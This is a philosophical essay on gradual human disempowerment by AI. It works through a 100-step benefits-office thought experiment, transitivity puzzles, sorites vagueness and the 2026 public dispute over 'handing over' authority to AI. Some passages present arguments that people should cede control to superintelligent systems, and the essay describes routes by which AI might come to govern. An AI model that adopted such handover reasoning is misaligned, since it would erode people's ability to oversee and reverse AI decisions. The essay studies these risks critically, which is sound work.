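# Judging a gradual loss of human agency to AI when each step seems acceptable

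## The problem: acceptable steps toward an unacceptable result

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small AI-driven changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes it from the more familiar fear of an abrupt takeover. The paper argues that people could lose their influence through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" as individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. This raises the question of how to judge a long series of changes when each one looks acceptable compared with the situation just before it, but the end result does not. Philosophers have long studied such series, using examples such as heaps of sand and faint electric shocks.

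### A benefits office in 100 steps

Suppose a public benefits office decides who receives housing support or disability payments. At stage 0, officials decide every case. Their work divides into 100 kinds of decision, such as whether a form is complete, whether a claimant's income is under the limit, whether to excuse a missed deadline, and whether to stop a payment on suspicion of fraud. Then the office hands one kind of decision to an AI system, and errors and costs fall. Some months later it hands over another kind, with the same result, and it continues this way through 100 steps. It also hands over appeals and rule-writing gradually, one category of appeal or one chapter of the rulebook at a time. At stage 100, the AI decides every case and writes the rules, and nobody can review or reverse what it does.

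Some real offices have taken early steps of this sort. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says that staff will make all the decisions. South Africa went further in 2020, when it began using an automated system to vet applicants for a new payment, the Social Relief of Distress grant. Two civil society groups challenged the system in court. As the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid, and the government appealed. At stage 100, it is no longer possible to challenge such a system in court, strike it down or appeal the ruling.

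The 100 steps are a thought experiment, not a forecast. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios depict a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although history gives reason to expect conflict, backlash and reversals. The South African lawsuit is a small example of such opposition. The objection weakens predictions of a smooth slide, but it matters much less to the question of how to judge the steps, because people who mean to resist still have to decide which steps to resist.

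A *stage* is a state of affairs in the series, and a *step* is the move from one stage to the next. Someone who uses *stepwise evaluation* judges each step only by comparing the stage after it with the stage just before it. To judge step 40, they compare an office that has handed over 40 kinds of decision with one that has handed over 39. Someone who uses *whole-path evaluation* judges a step as part of the series, including where the series is likely to end.

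*Agency* is the ability of people, individually or together, to understand, make and reverse the decisions that shape their lives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of a system. They need the practical ability to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. By that standard, an office can give most of its casework to an AI and leave the public's agency largely intact if claimants can still appeal to a person and the legislature can still change the rules or switch the system off.

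Writers on AI risk describe the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect control to slip away through "small, apparently sensible decisions, each justified by time saved or costs reduced". Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such route, accumulated delegation, in which each transfer of a decision could be reasonable but the transfers together could weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, has an entry for loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people "delegating key decisions to AI systems". Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that closely resembles stage 100. It has less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and its citizens still vote but can no longer influence how it governs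 them.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Someone who looks at the office one step at a time, and then looks at where it ended up, may find all of the following plausible:

1. Every stage is better than the stage before it.
2. Stage 100 is worse than stage 0.
3. "Better than" is transitive: whenever A is better than B, and B better than C, A is also better than C.

Transitivity is hard to doubt in ordinary cases. The philosopher Muñoz gives an example in *Sources of Transitivity*. Hot coffee is better than lukewarm coffee, and lukewarm coffee is better than no coffee, so it seems to follow that hot coffee is better than no coffee. Muñoz adds that almost every philosopher who discusses the principle endorses it.

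Stage 2 is better than stage 1, and stage 1 is better than stage 0, so by transitivity stage 2 is better than stage 0. Stage 3 is better than stage 2, so it is also better than stage 0. After 99 uses of transitivity, we conclude that stage 100 is better than stage 0, which contradicts the claim that it is worse. We therefore have to reject at least one of the claims, and rejecting any of them has a drawback.

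The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to deny that stage 100 is worse. Anyone who does this and keeps the other two claims must accept that stage 100 is the best of all 101 stages, not just a tolerable one. That makes it better than any stage in which people could still overrule the machine.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic hold a view close to this one. They think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Once AI is demonstrably better than every person at curing disease or averting disasters, they argue, it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, to keep control from it. Similarly, if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. This is a good argument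 for a single step with measurable results. It is weaker for stage 100, because a government can order driverless cars off its roads again, while people at stage 100 may no longer be able to take back control.

Others reject the conclusion outright. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that society must not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. Taken literally, his statement ranks stage 100 below stage 0, however few errors the AI makes.

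A more radical response is to give up transitivity. Muñoz briefly sets out the standard argument against doing so, which comes from economics and decision theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with C. That person should be willing to pay to swap C for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay once more to swap A for C, and will then have spent money only to end up with C again. Voters who rank each stage of the office above the last, but stage 0 above stage 100, can be exploited in the same way, and they end up worse off because nobody can reverse stage 100 to get them back to stage 0. They pay for 100 apparent improvements and remain permanently in a stage they rank below the one they started in.

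Keeping the other two claims requires giving up more than transitivity. Together they form a circle, in which each stage is better than the one before and the first is better than the last. To accept that, one must also reject a weaker principle, which Muñoz calls acyclicity: if a chain of "better than" leads from A down to Z, then Z is not better than A. A cautious critic of transitivity might say only that stage 100 *is not better* than stage 0, but this drops the claim that it is worse. Philosophers who take circles seriously do so mainly because how good an outcome is may depend on what one compares it with, an idea found in Temkin (2014), *Rethinking the Good*.

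The remaining claim is that every step is an improvement. Since every step reduced errors and costs, someone who denies this claim must judge a stage by more than those two measures. Amodei has suggested something similar. According to Mills, he expects many cases in which people will "want to stay in charge" even when an AI would decide better. If so, a step can improve decisions and still be the wrong one to take.

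Anyone who denies that the steps bring steady improvement must either identify the bad step or explain how there can be one that nobody is able to identify. It might be the 26th or the 71st, and an official who has to sign off on the 26th will reasonably ask what is wrong with it when the 25th was fine. The denial is a little easier to defend than it first appears, because a step can fail to be an improvement without making things worse. The stages before and after it might be equally good, or they might be related in some looser way that is neither equality nor a ranking.

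### "Acceptable" is weaker than "better"

People who approve a step usually claim that it is acceptable, and seldom that it makes things better overall, which is much harder to show. If "acceptable" means "at most slightly worse than what came before", then every step can be acceptable even though stage 100 is far worse than stage 0, because a hundred small losses can add up to a large one. This is not a paradox, since it is consistent with "better than" being transitive.

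For example, a tenant may accept a 1 percent rent increase because moving would be more trouble than it is worth. If the landlord repeats the increase 100 times, the rent ends at about 2.7 times its original level. The tenant would be wrong to infer from the small size of each increase that the total was also small.

Relations much closer to "better" have the same problem. Hájek and Rabinowicz use a relation they call "almost better" to explain a well-known puzzle about ever larger and less happy populations. They note that "almost better", unlike "better", is not transitive and allows circles. So even if each stage of change in an office is almost better than the one before, we can't infer from this how the last stage compares with the first.

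When a minister defends the office by pointing out that every step was acceptable, the strength of the defence depends on what "acceptable" meant each time. If it meant "better", the defence is strong, and the three claims really do conflict. If it meant "at most slightly worse", "nobody complained" or "within the law", every step could have been acceptable and the result still disastrous. The meaning may also drift over a long series, with early steps approved because they were clear gains and later ones because they did little harm.

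### Adding up the steps

Numbers make this easier to see, but they have to be invented because nobody has a working measure of agency. Sienicki and Sienicki represent agency by an index between 0 and 1 and say that this is not a calibrated scale.

Let the value of stage *k* be

V(*k*) = *k* − *k*²/50.

The first term is the benefit, which grows by 1 with each step because of the errors and costs that the step saves. The second term is the loss of agency, which grows by a larger amount with each step. Step *k* adds (2*k* − 1)/50 to this loss, or 0.02 plus another 0.04 for every kind of decision that the AI already makes. Handing over one kind of decision therefore adds very little to the loss when officials still make the other 99, but far more when they make hardly any.

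There is some reason to expect the harm to rise like this, though the exact curve is arbitrary. An official who no longer checks incomes can still recognise a bad fraud ruling from long experience of related cases, but an official who decides nothing has no such experience. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to exercise that judgement, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest what the AI decides.

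| Step | Benefit | Loss of agency | Change in value | Value of the stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | +0.98 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.98 | +0.02 | 12.50 |
| 26 | 1 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 12.48 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 2.02 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.98 | −2.98 | −100 |

Value climbs to a peak of 12.5 at stage 25, falls back to zero at stage 50, and reaches minus 100 at stage 100. Now add up the changes over all the steps:

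[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(100) − V(99)] = V(100) − V(0) = −100.

When the changes are added up, the value of each middle stage appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the last stage's value minus the first's. This holds for any values, not just those given by the formula above. If the last stage is worth less than the first, the sum is negative, so at least one step must be a loss. Here the total loss is 100 over 100 steps, so at least one step must lose 1 or more.

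The first losing step is the 26th, which lowers the value by 0.02, too little for anyone to notice. The step before it raised the value by 0.02, so to spot the turn an observer would have to tell a tiny gain from a tiny loss, in a programme that began with gains of almost 1. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in military AI, warning that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. Missing the exact peak does little damage in itself, since an office that stops at stage 30 still has a value of 12. The damage comes from continuing for another 70 steps.

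Stepwise evaluation can work. In this example, an evaluator with perfect instruments who approved only real improvements would stop at stage 25, the best stage. The problem arises when evaluators approve steps that are acceptable but not improvements. An evaluator who approves any step that loses less than 1 would continue to stage 50, where all the gains have been lost. One who approves any loss under 3 would continue to stage 100.

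A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem either, because the office can take smaller steps. If it splits each of the 100 steps into 100 equal parts and the same curve applies, each part causes a loss of less than 0.03. An evaluator who overlooks losses of that size will approve all 10,000 parts, and the result will still be minus 100.

People who do look at the whole path can make a different mistake. Suppose the office runs a careful pilot of the first step, finds a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.02, and multiplies by 100. It predicts a total of plus 98, but the true total is minus 100. The pilot and the multiplication were both accurate. The forecast is off by 198 because each handover adds a further loss of 0.04 for every handover before it. The 100 kinds of decision make 4,950 pairs, and 4,950 times 0.04 is 198. No pilot of a single step could have revealed this loss, because with one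 kind of decision handed over there are no pairs yet. Evaluating the whole path therefore requires some idea of how the steps affect one another, as well as a longer time horizon.

All of this assumes that the value of a stage can sit on one numerical scale, with values ordered like numbers on a line. Muñoz shows that without this assumption, transitivity isn't guaranteed, even if one thing is better than another exactly when its value is higher and a thing's value stays the same whatever it is compared with. A ranking that combines several dimensions by something other than addition can then run in a circle.

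The proof that some step is a loss assumes only that the stages can be ranked on a single line from worse to better, because a quantity that rises at every step cannot end below where it began. Adding up the gains and losses also requires that people can measure the differences between stages in a common unit. Both assumptions look more doubtful when applied to a benefits office. It is not obvious how many avoided wrongful refusals would make up for having no one to appeal to, or that any such number exists. Spectrum arguments rely on this doubt.

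## What is lost when agency is lost, and whether the loss is bad

The minus 100 at the end of the benefits-office example is invented, and someone who would happily live at stage 100 has no reason to accept it. The claim that stage 100 is worse than stage 0 needs its own defence, which depends on what people lose between the two stages and whether a good enough AI could make up for it.

### Three ways to be disempowered

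Philosophers distinguish the power to do things from power over other people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, builds on their work to describe three things that could happen to people when AI gains power. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, whereas the office gives its power away, but the distinctions apply to both cases.

*Domination* means living under someone's illegitimate power. People have power over others to the extent that they can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Having such power is not always wrong. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether those who hold it could use it against the interests of the people under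 it. Illegitimate power does not have to be used to count as domination, so a master who never gives an order still dominates his servants.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social ties and doing things that seem worthwhile. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Losing democracy does not by itself disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because under a human dictator a human still makes those decisions.

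At stage 100 these losses are present to different degrees. A claimant gets the right payment sooner than before, so she is not incapacitated and is probably better off. But the AI could stop her payment tomorrow and nobody could reverse it, so she is dominated even if that never happens. The public has also lost its say over the welfare rules. This is only a small part of disenfranchisement, which would be complete only if the public had also lost its say over courts, budgets, armies and companies.

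Bales deliberately leaves open whether any of this is bad. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a people losing democratic control of one. He also concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or become richer but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

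Relative disempowerment can go very far without lowering anyone's standard of living. Suppose people own 90 percent of the world's capital and AI-run businesses control the other 10 percent. After spending, the human holdings grow by 3 percent a year and the AI holdings by 5 percent. The human share falls to 57 percent after 100 years, 16 percent after 200 and less than 3 percent after 300. Over those 300 years, the human holdings grow about 7,000-fold. Someone who judged each year only by whether people had become richer would approve of every year.

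David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the relative kind to eventually become the absolute kind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he describes a long, pleasant period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Then land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce. A family living on one acre now uses resources that could run perhaps millions of simulated beings, and others in the economy start to see the family as criminally decadent.

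The figures above show how this could happen to people who are 7,000 times richer. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, their holdings after 300 years will buy only about a thirtieth of the land they could have bought at the start. Duvenaud concedes that people might instead keep collecting some small rent forever, and says he has no decisive argument that they won't.

### What a benevolent AI could replace

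One reason to value agency is that it protects other things people care about. Duvenaud tells Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If protection were all that mattered, people would lose nothing by ceding agency to an AI that was certain to stay benevolent and competent, because they would no longer need the protection.

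The difficulty is in the words "certain to stay that way". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in each decade the AI's aims have a 1 percent chance of drifting away from what is good for people. If people can notice this and replace the system within the decade, they should expect half a decade of bad rule over 50 decades (50 × 0.01). If they can't replace it, every decade after the drift is bad as well. The chance that the drift has happened by decade *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, and summing this over 50 decades gives an expected total of about 11 bad decades.

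The calculation shows how valuable it is to be able to remove a ruler, whether human or AI. It doesn't show that people govern better than an AI would, since human governments go wrong too, and probably more often than this.

Agency may also be good in itself. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that even if an AI really did act in humanity's best interests, people would lose something for which no reward could compensate. He compares humanity under such an AI to a person under conservatorship, who is placed in a guardian's care because they cannot make decisions in their own interests.

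Krook supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were content, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook cites the escaped slave and campaigner Frederick Douglass to argue that the contentment was not real. This is a good answer to the slave owners, but it doesn't show that autonomy matters apart from happiness, because the slaves had neither. A better test would compare two people with equally comfortable lives, one who chose her own work, home and partner, and another for whom an infallible guardian made the same choices. Anyone who would rather be the first person values agency for itself, however good the guardian is.

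The size of this value is much harder to determine. If no reward could compensate for even a small loss of autonomy, the office would be wrong to take its first step, and people would be wrong to let an accountant handle their taxes. If the principle applies only to a total loss, it rules out stage 100 but does not help an official decide what to do at step 26. The guardian analogy is also imperfect, because courts appoint guardians for people who lack the capacity to decide, and an AI's superiority would not by itself make anyone incapable. Krook does, however, expect people to lose skills they stop using.

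The remaining reason is that making a correct decision does not give someone the right to rule. A neighbour who works out the right housing payment for a claimant does not gain the authority to set it. Amodei applies the same thought to governments in the post quoted in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* (Nash, 2026). He writes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it produces better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, thinks it would not justify autocracy even if it were true, and says the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

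On this view, benevolence and competence don't give a ruler the right to rule. Consent can, as it does for the basketball coach, and a parliament could in principle pass a law putting an AI in charge of benefits. That would be an ordinary act of government as long as later parliaments could repeal it. At stage 100 they can't, and everyone born afterwards lives under a ruler they didn't choose and can't dismiss.

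In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that the demand for consent should apply much earlier. Lovely thinks a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei and others have already answered this for everyone. Lovely also predicts that no public would vote to build it. That prediction could be wrong, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a company that asks people how its AI should behave still hasn't asked them whether they want it.

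### Delegation that people can take back

Whether people can undo their delegation matters more for both protection and legitimacy than how much they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence, which can happen while they remain alive and prosperous.

A legal right to take decisions back is not enough to preserve human agency. Suppose that at stage 60 the legislature may still order the office to return disability assessments to human officials, but everyone who knew how to do them has retired. Any minister would know in advance that the order would leave claimants without payments for months, so the right would be unusable in practice.

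A mistake also does more harm if people can't reverse it. On the curve used earlier, stage 60 has a value of minus 12. If the office can return from there to stage 25, it regains 24.5 units and the loss is temporary, but otherwise it stays worse off than when it started.

This suggests comparing stage 100 with a variant in which the AI also decides every case and drafts every rule, but people can dismiss it within a year and still know how to do the work. It is far from obvious that this variant is worse than stage 0. People have given up a lot of control over daily decisions but very little protection, because errors are rare, payments are fast and they can still dismiss the AI. They have also kept their standing as the people who authorise the system. Some people who look forward to handing over authority may have this variant in mind, while their critics are thinking of stage 100.

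### The aristocrats and the impartial view

Some people defend even a permanent loss of influence, as long as it is peaceful, on the impartial view that everyone's interests count equally. They point to the aristocrats who lost much of their power as a result of the Industrial Revolution, a loss that hardly anyone now regrets. Because the economy was growing, others could become richer without an individual aristocrat having to become poorer, and most of the rest of the population gained.

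Humanity's position could be similar. Even if AI systems pursued their own goals and came to hold most of the power, people could still do well by trading with them. People would have no labour worth buying, but they could live on land, shares and savings, as retirees do. The law could protect them as it already protects individuals, even though the rest of society could easily overpower any one person. If AI systems are conscious or have interests, their gains count too. Parents are glad to see their children grow up and pursue their own goals. From an impartial point of view, it seems arbitrary to give a mind less weight because it runs on silicon.

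Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the same history, that property rights may not protect humans who own a machine economy they neither run nor understand. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, he tells Wiblin, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while their civilisation became much richer. Kings did worse, starting with absolute power and ending as figureheads.

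These two readings are compatible, since society as a whole gained while a group that held every advantage lost its position. Duvenaud is concerned with the group, while the impartial view counts everybody, so the history can't decide between them. But it does weaken the promise that owning property will keep people safe. As Duvenaud points out, laws that protect the weak have so far operated among people of roughly similar abilities. Nobody has had to enforce a contract against a party far more intelligent than any judge.

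The comparison has two further problems. First, the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline plainly had interests. If AI systems turn out to have none, a transfer of power from people to AI does not in itself benefit anyone. Second, the aristocrats lost their privileges but kept what everyone else was gaining, such as being able to vote, work and stand for office. Humans at stage 100 have no equivalent, because nobody there has any say that they could share.

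Duvenaud answers the impartial view more directly by arguing that nobody has to choose between humanity and a better future. People who stay in charge and flourish can still create a civilisation of artificial minds if they come to believe it would be wonderful. He says it would be surprising if existing people had to die or suffer before those minds could exist in the best possible world. Without a deliberate choice, competition would decide the outcome, and it tends to favour whatever grows fastest, which might be something nobody would endorse.

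Wiblin challenges him on his assumption that humans determine what is valuable. If some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, a future run by machines could be good even if no human ever approved it. The example of the aristocrats strengthens this objection, because people who hold power are poor judges of whether to share it. If the aristocrats had kept control until they were persuaded to extend the vote, ordinary people might have waited a very long time for it.

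A more modest argument about timing still holds. If people refuse to hand over power and later decide they were wrong, they can still hand it over, which is a strong reason to wait before giving it up permanently. The reason isn't conclusive, because if artificial minds matter morally, the delay may harm them.

### If the AI decides better

Mills attributes to some Anthropic employees the view that refusing a handover becomes irrational once AI decides better. This view assumes only that people should give each decision to whoever makes it best, not that AI has interests. Krook sees the strength of this argument, though he dreads the result. He expects that it will eventually become "illogical" for people to decide for themselves, and describes a trap in which they can either assert their agency and do worse or submit.

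The argument for handing decisions to AI works well when everyone agrees on what counts as doing better, as with reducing road deaths or checking whether a benefit claimant's income is under the limit. It works less well for deciding how high the limit should be. An AI may predict the effects of each possible limit more accurately than any minister, but someone still has to decide how much a poor family's rent matters compared with a taxpayer's wages. A defender of the argument can reply that the AI could learn people's values and weigh these things as they would. Perhaps it could, but people would still need a way to check that it had, and to object if it hadn't.

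Supporters also say that people should hand over decisions only once the AI is *demonstrably* better, but this requires people who can understand the evidence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. In the office, officials can compare the AI's early rulings with their own. By step 80 hardly anyone can do this, and the evidence that the AI decides better comes mostly from the AI itself.

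Handing over any one kind of decision to AI may be right while people still make the others, but handing over all of them removes the human experience that made each handover safe.

One compromise is for AI to advise while people keep the final say. People who usually follow good advice get most of its benefits, losing only some speed and whatever they miss when they foolishly ignore it. But this protects their agency only if they sometimes reject the advice for reasons of their own. Duvenaud expects politicians to become little more than "passthroughs" for AI systems, and he thinks this will at first make voters feel better represented.

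Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, uses the term "silent consensus" for the attitude of many people who expect a handover to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard and presents his own views, not his employer's. He said that people expect this outcome because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball rejects the consensus, arguing that people who held it 5 or 10 years ago would have expected far more joblessness and disempowerment by now than there has been. He admits that he may be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

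*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and fits Ball's description. The builder expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't want this but thought it much better than everyone dying. He may be right, but he is comparing stage 100 with extinction. Whether stage 100 is better than stage 0 is a separate question, which matters as long as people can stay near stage 0 or stop somewhere in between.

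### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments reached the press on 25 November 2026, when Mills reported in the news outlet Axios that belief in handing over some decisions is common inside Anthropic. Her sources are unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold the belief or how far they would take it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Ball told Mills that it is extremely common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, and that some of them think it would be good.

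Executives at rival companies, including Wang, whose objection appears above, had already been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". According to Castro, he also told a *New York Times* conference that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Wang seems less sure that anyone can prevent it. Nash reports that a few days earlier, Wang had said it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He can consistently think a handover is both wrong and likely, but his doubt makes his objection less reassuring.

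In his denial the same day, Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. He wrote that handing over government is a terrible idea, but that his views on automating tasks are mixed. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, lists limits that Amodei would accept. Companies may need to restrict how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI, and to slow or stop some uses while people adjust to losing their jobs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), reports that Amodei also wrote in the post that even where AI does something better, people may want to keep doing it themselves so that they continue to understand and control what matters to them.

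Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. The first remark concerns cases like emergency medicine, not government, and the second describes a possibility without recommending it. But deciding who gets what share of the economy is one of the main things governments do, and it is hard to see as only a task.

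### When tasks add up to governing

Amodei's distinction is clear in the cases he mentions. A car that drives someone to work does not govern them. The benefits office is harder to classify, because each of its 100 steps hands over something that looks like a task. Excusing a missed deadline involves some judgement, but a junior official does it several times a day. Even writing rules looks like a task if the request is to redraft chapter 4 of the rulebook so that it agrees with chapter 3. By the end, the AI writes the rules, applies them, settles disputes about them and decides who receives public money, so it governs that part of life without anyone having voted to let it.

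AI companies may be going through a similar series. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI. People's role would eventually shrink to reading the results of experiments and reviewing the AI's reports. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Writing a function and running an experiment are both tasks, but together such tasks settle what the next AI system will be like. People can therefore lose control of something important by handing over tasks alone, without anyone deciding to hand over government. Amodei's wish for limits here suggests that he sees the danger too.

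Whether a handover is merely a task therefore depends partly on what the AI already does and on what people can still refuse or reverse. Redrafting chapter 4 is clerical work when officials write the other chapters and a minister reads the result, but it is part of governing when the AI has written all the other chapters and the minister signs without reading. A society that wanted to maintain Amodei's distinction would have to track all the tasks it had handed over, and it would struggle to identify the one with which the AI began to govern.

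## Vague boundaries: when do people stop being in charge?

People are clearly in charge of the benefits office at stage 0 and clearly not at stage 100, yet no single handover seems to make the difference. The phrase "in charge" is *vague*, meaning that it has clear cases on both sides and no visible line between them. An ancient argument that relies on vagueness would prove that people are still in charge at stage 100. The same argument run backwards would prove that they never were. Both versions fail, and so does the popular warning that the first step must be wrong because nobody can say where to stop. But a warning that the first step will probably lead to the others can be sound.

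### From the heap to the office

The *sorites* argument is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of wheat make a heap. If a million grains make a heap, so do 999,999, and if 999,999 do, so do 999,998. After 999,999 such steps, we conclude that a single grain makes a heap.

A sorites argument about the office needs only two premises:

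1. People are in charge of the office at stage 0.
2. If people are in charge at any stage, they are also in charge at the next one.
3. Therefore, people are in charge at stage 100.

The first and second premises give us stage 1. Applying the second premise again gives us stage 2, and after 100 such inferences we reach stage 100. Each inference has the form "if A then B; A; therefore B", which is one of the safest kinds of reasoning.

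The second premise is the *tolerance principle*, which holds that one small change makes no difference to whether a word applies. This is easy to believe when officials decide 51 kinds of case at stage 49 and one fewer at stage 50. It would be strange if people stopped running the office because a machine had taken over checking whether forms were complete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. People are not in charge at stage 100, and giving officials back one kind of decision would not put them in charge. Repeating this step 100 times leads to the conclusion that people were not in charge at stage 0 either. Anyone who trusts this reasoning must therefore accept that people are both in charge and not in charge at every stage.

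The tolerance principle is plausible only if each step is small in every respect that matters. Oms and Zardini, in *An Introduction to the Sorites Paradox*, note that a heap depends on shape as well as number, since 100,000 grains in a row on the floor are not a heap. Being in charge likewise depends on who hears appeals, who writes the rules and whether the legislature can switch the system off. The imagined office hands over these powers gradually too, but a real government might abolish all appeals in a single vote, which would plainly make a difference. Checking for a step like that is worthwhile before calling a real series vague.

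Stage 50 of the imagined office is a *borderline case*, because it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that people are in charge. More research would not settle the question, since someone could know exactly who decides what and still be unsure whether people are in charge. It is also unclear where the borderline cases begin and end. Stage 30, for example, might be a borderline case or a clear one. Philosophers call this further uncertainty *higher-order vagueness*.

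### Four accounts of where the argument fails

Hardly anyone wants to deny that people are in charge at stage 0, or to accept that they still are at stage 100. The remaining options are to reject the tolerance principle or to find fault with the logic. Oms and Zardini report that the great majority of solutions reject the principle. In ordinary logic, rejecting it has the startling consequence that people are in charge at some stage but not at the very next one.

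*Epistemicists* accept this consequence. They hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. Suppose the 48th handover ends people's control of the office. Then people are in charge at stage 10 but not at stages 50 and 90. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who gave the classic modern defence of the view, argues that knowledge requires a margin for error. People can know that they are in charge at one stage only if they are also in charge at the stages very close to it. If the margin is five stages, they can know that they are in charge up to stage 42 and that they are not in charge from stage 53 onwards, so at stage 50 they cannot know that they have lost control.

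People who wait to stop until they know they have lost control will stop at stage 53, five stages too late. If they instead stop as soon as they can no longer be sure they have control, they will stop at stage 43, while they still have it.

Epistemicists can keep ordinary logic, but they have to explain what could fix a boundary at exactly the 48th step. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers use the phrase, in a way too complex for anyone to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this adds further mysteries, and notes that even supporters find the view intuitively implausible.

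According to *supervaluationists*, there is no hidden boundary, because speakers never decided on one. A vague phrase can be made exact in many acceptable ways, and a statement using it is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose people count as "in charge" if officials decide at least a minimum number of the 100 kinds of case, and any minimum from 30 to 70 is acceptable. At stage 10 officials decide 90 kinds, so "people are in charge" is true. At stage 90 they decide 10, so it is false. At stage 50 they decide 50, which meets some of the acceptable minimums but not others, so it is neither true nor false.

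Every acceptable minimum puts the loss of control at some step between the 31st and the 71st, so the tolerance principle is false. But different minimums put it at different steps. A public inquiry could truthfully report that one of the handovers ended public control, and also that this was not true of any particular handover. Critics find it hard to accept that "some step did it" can be true when "this step did it" is not true of any step. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular step, and they deny that there is one.

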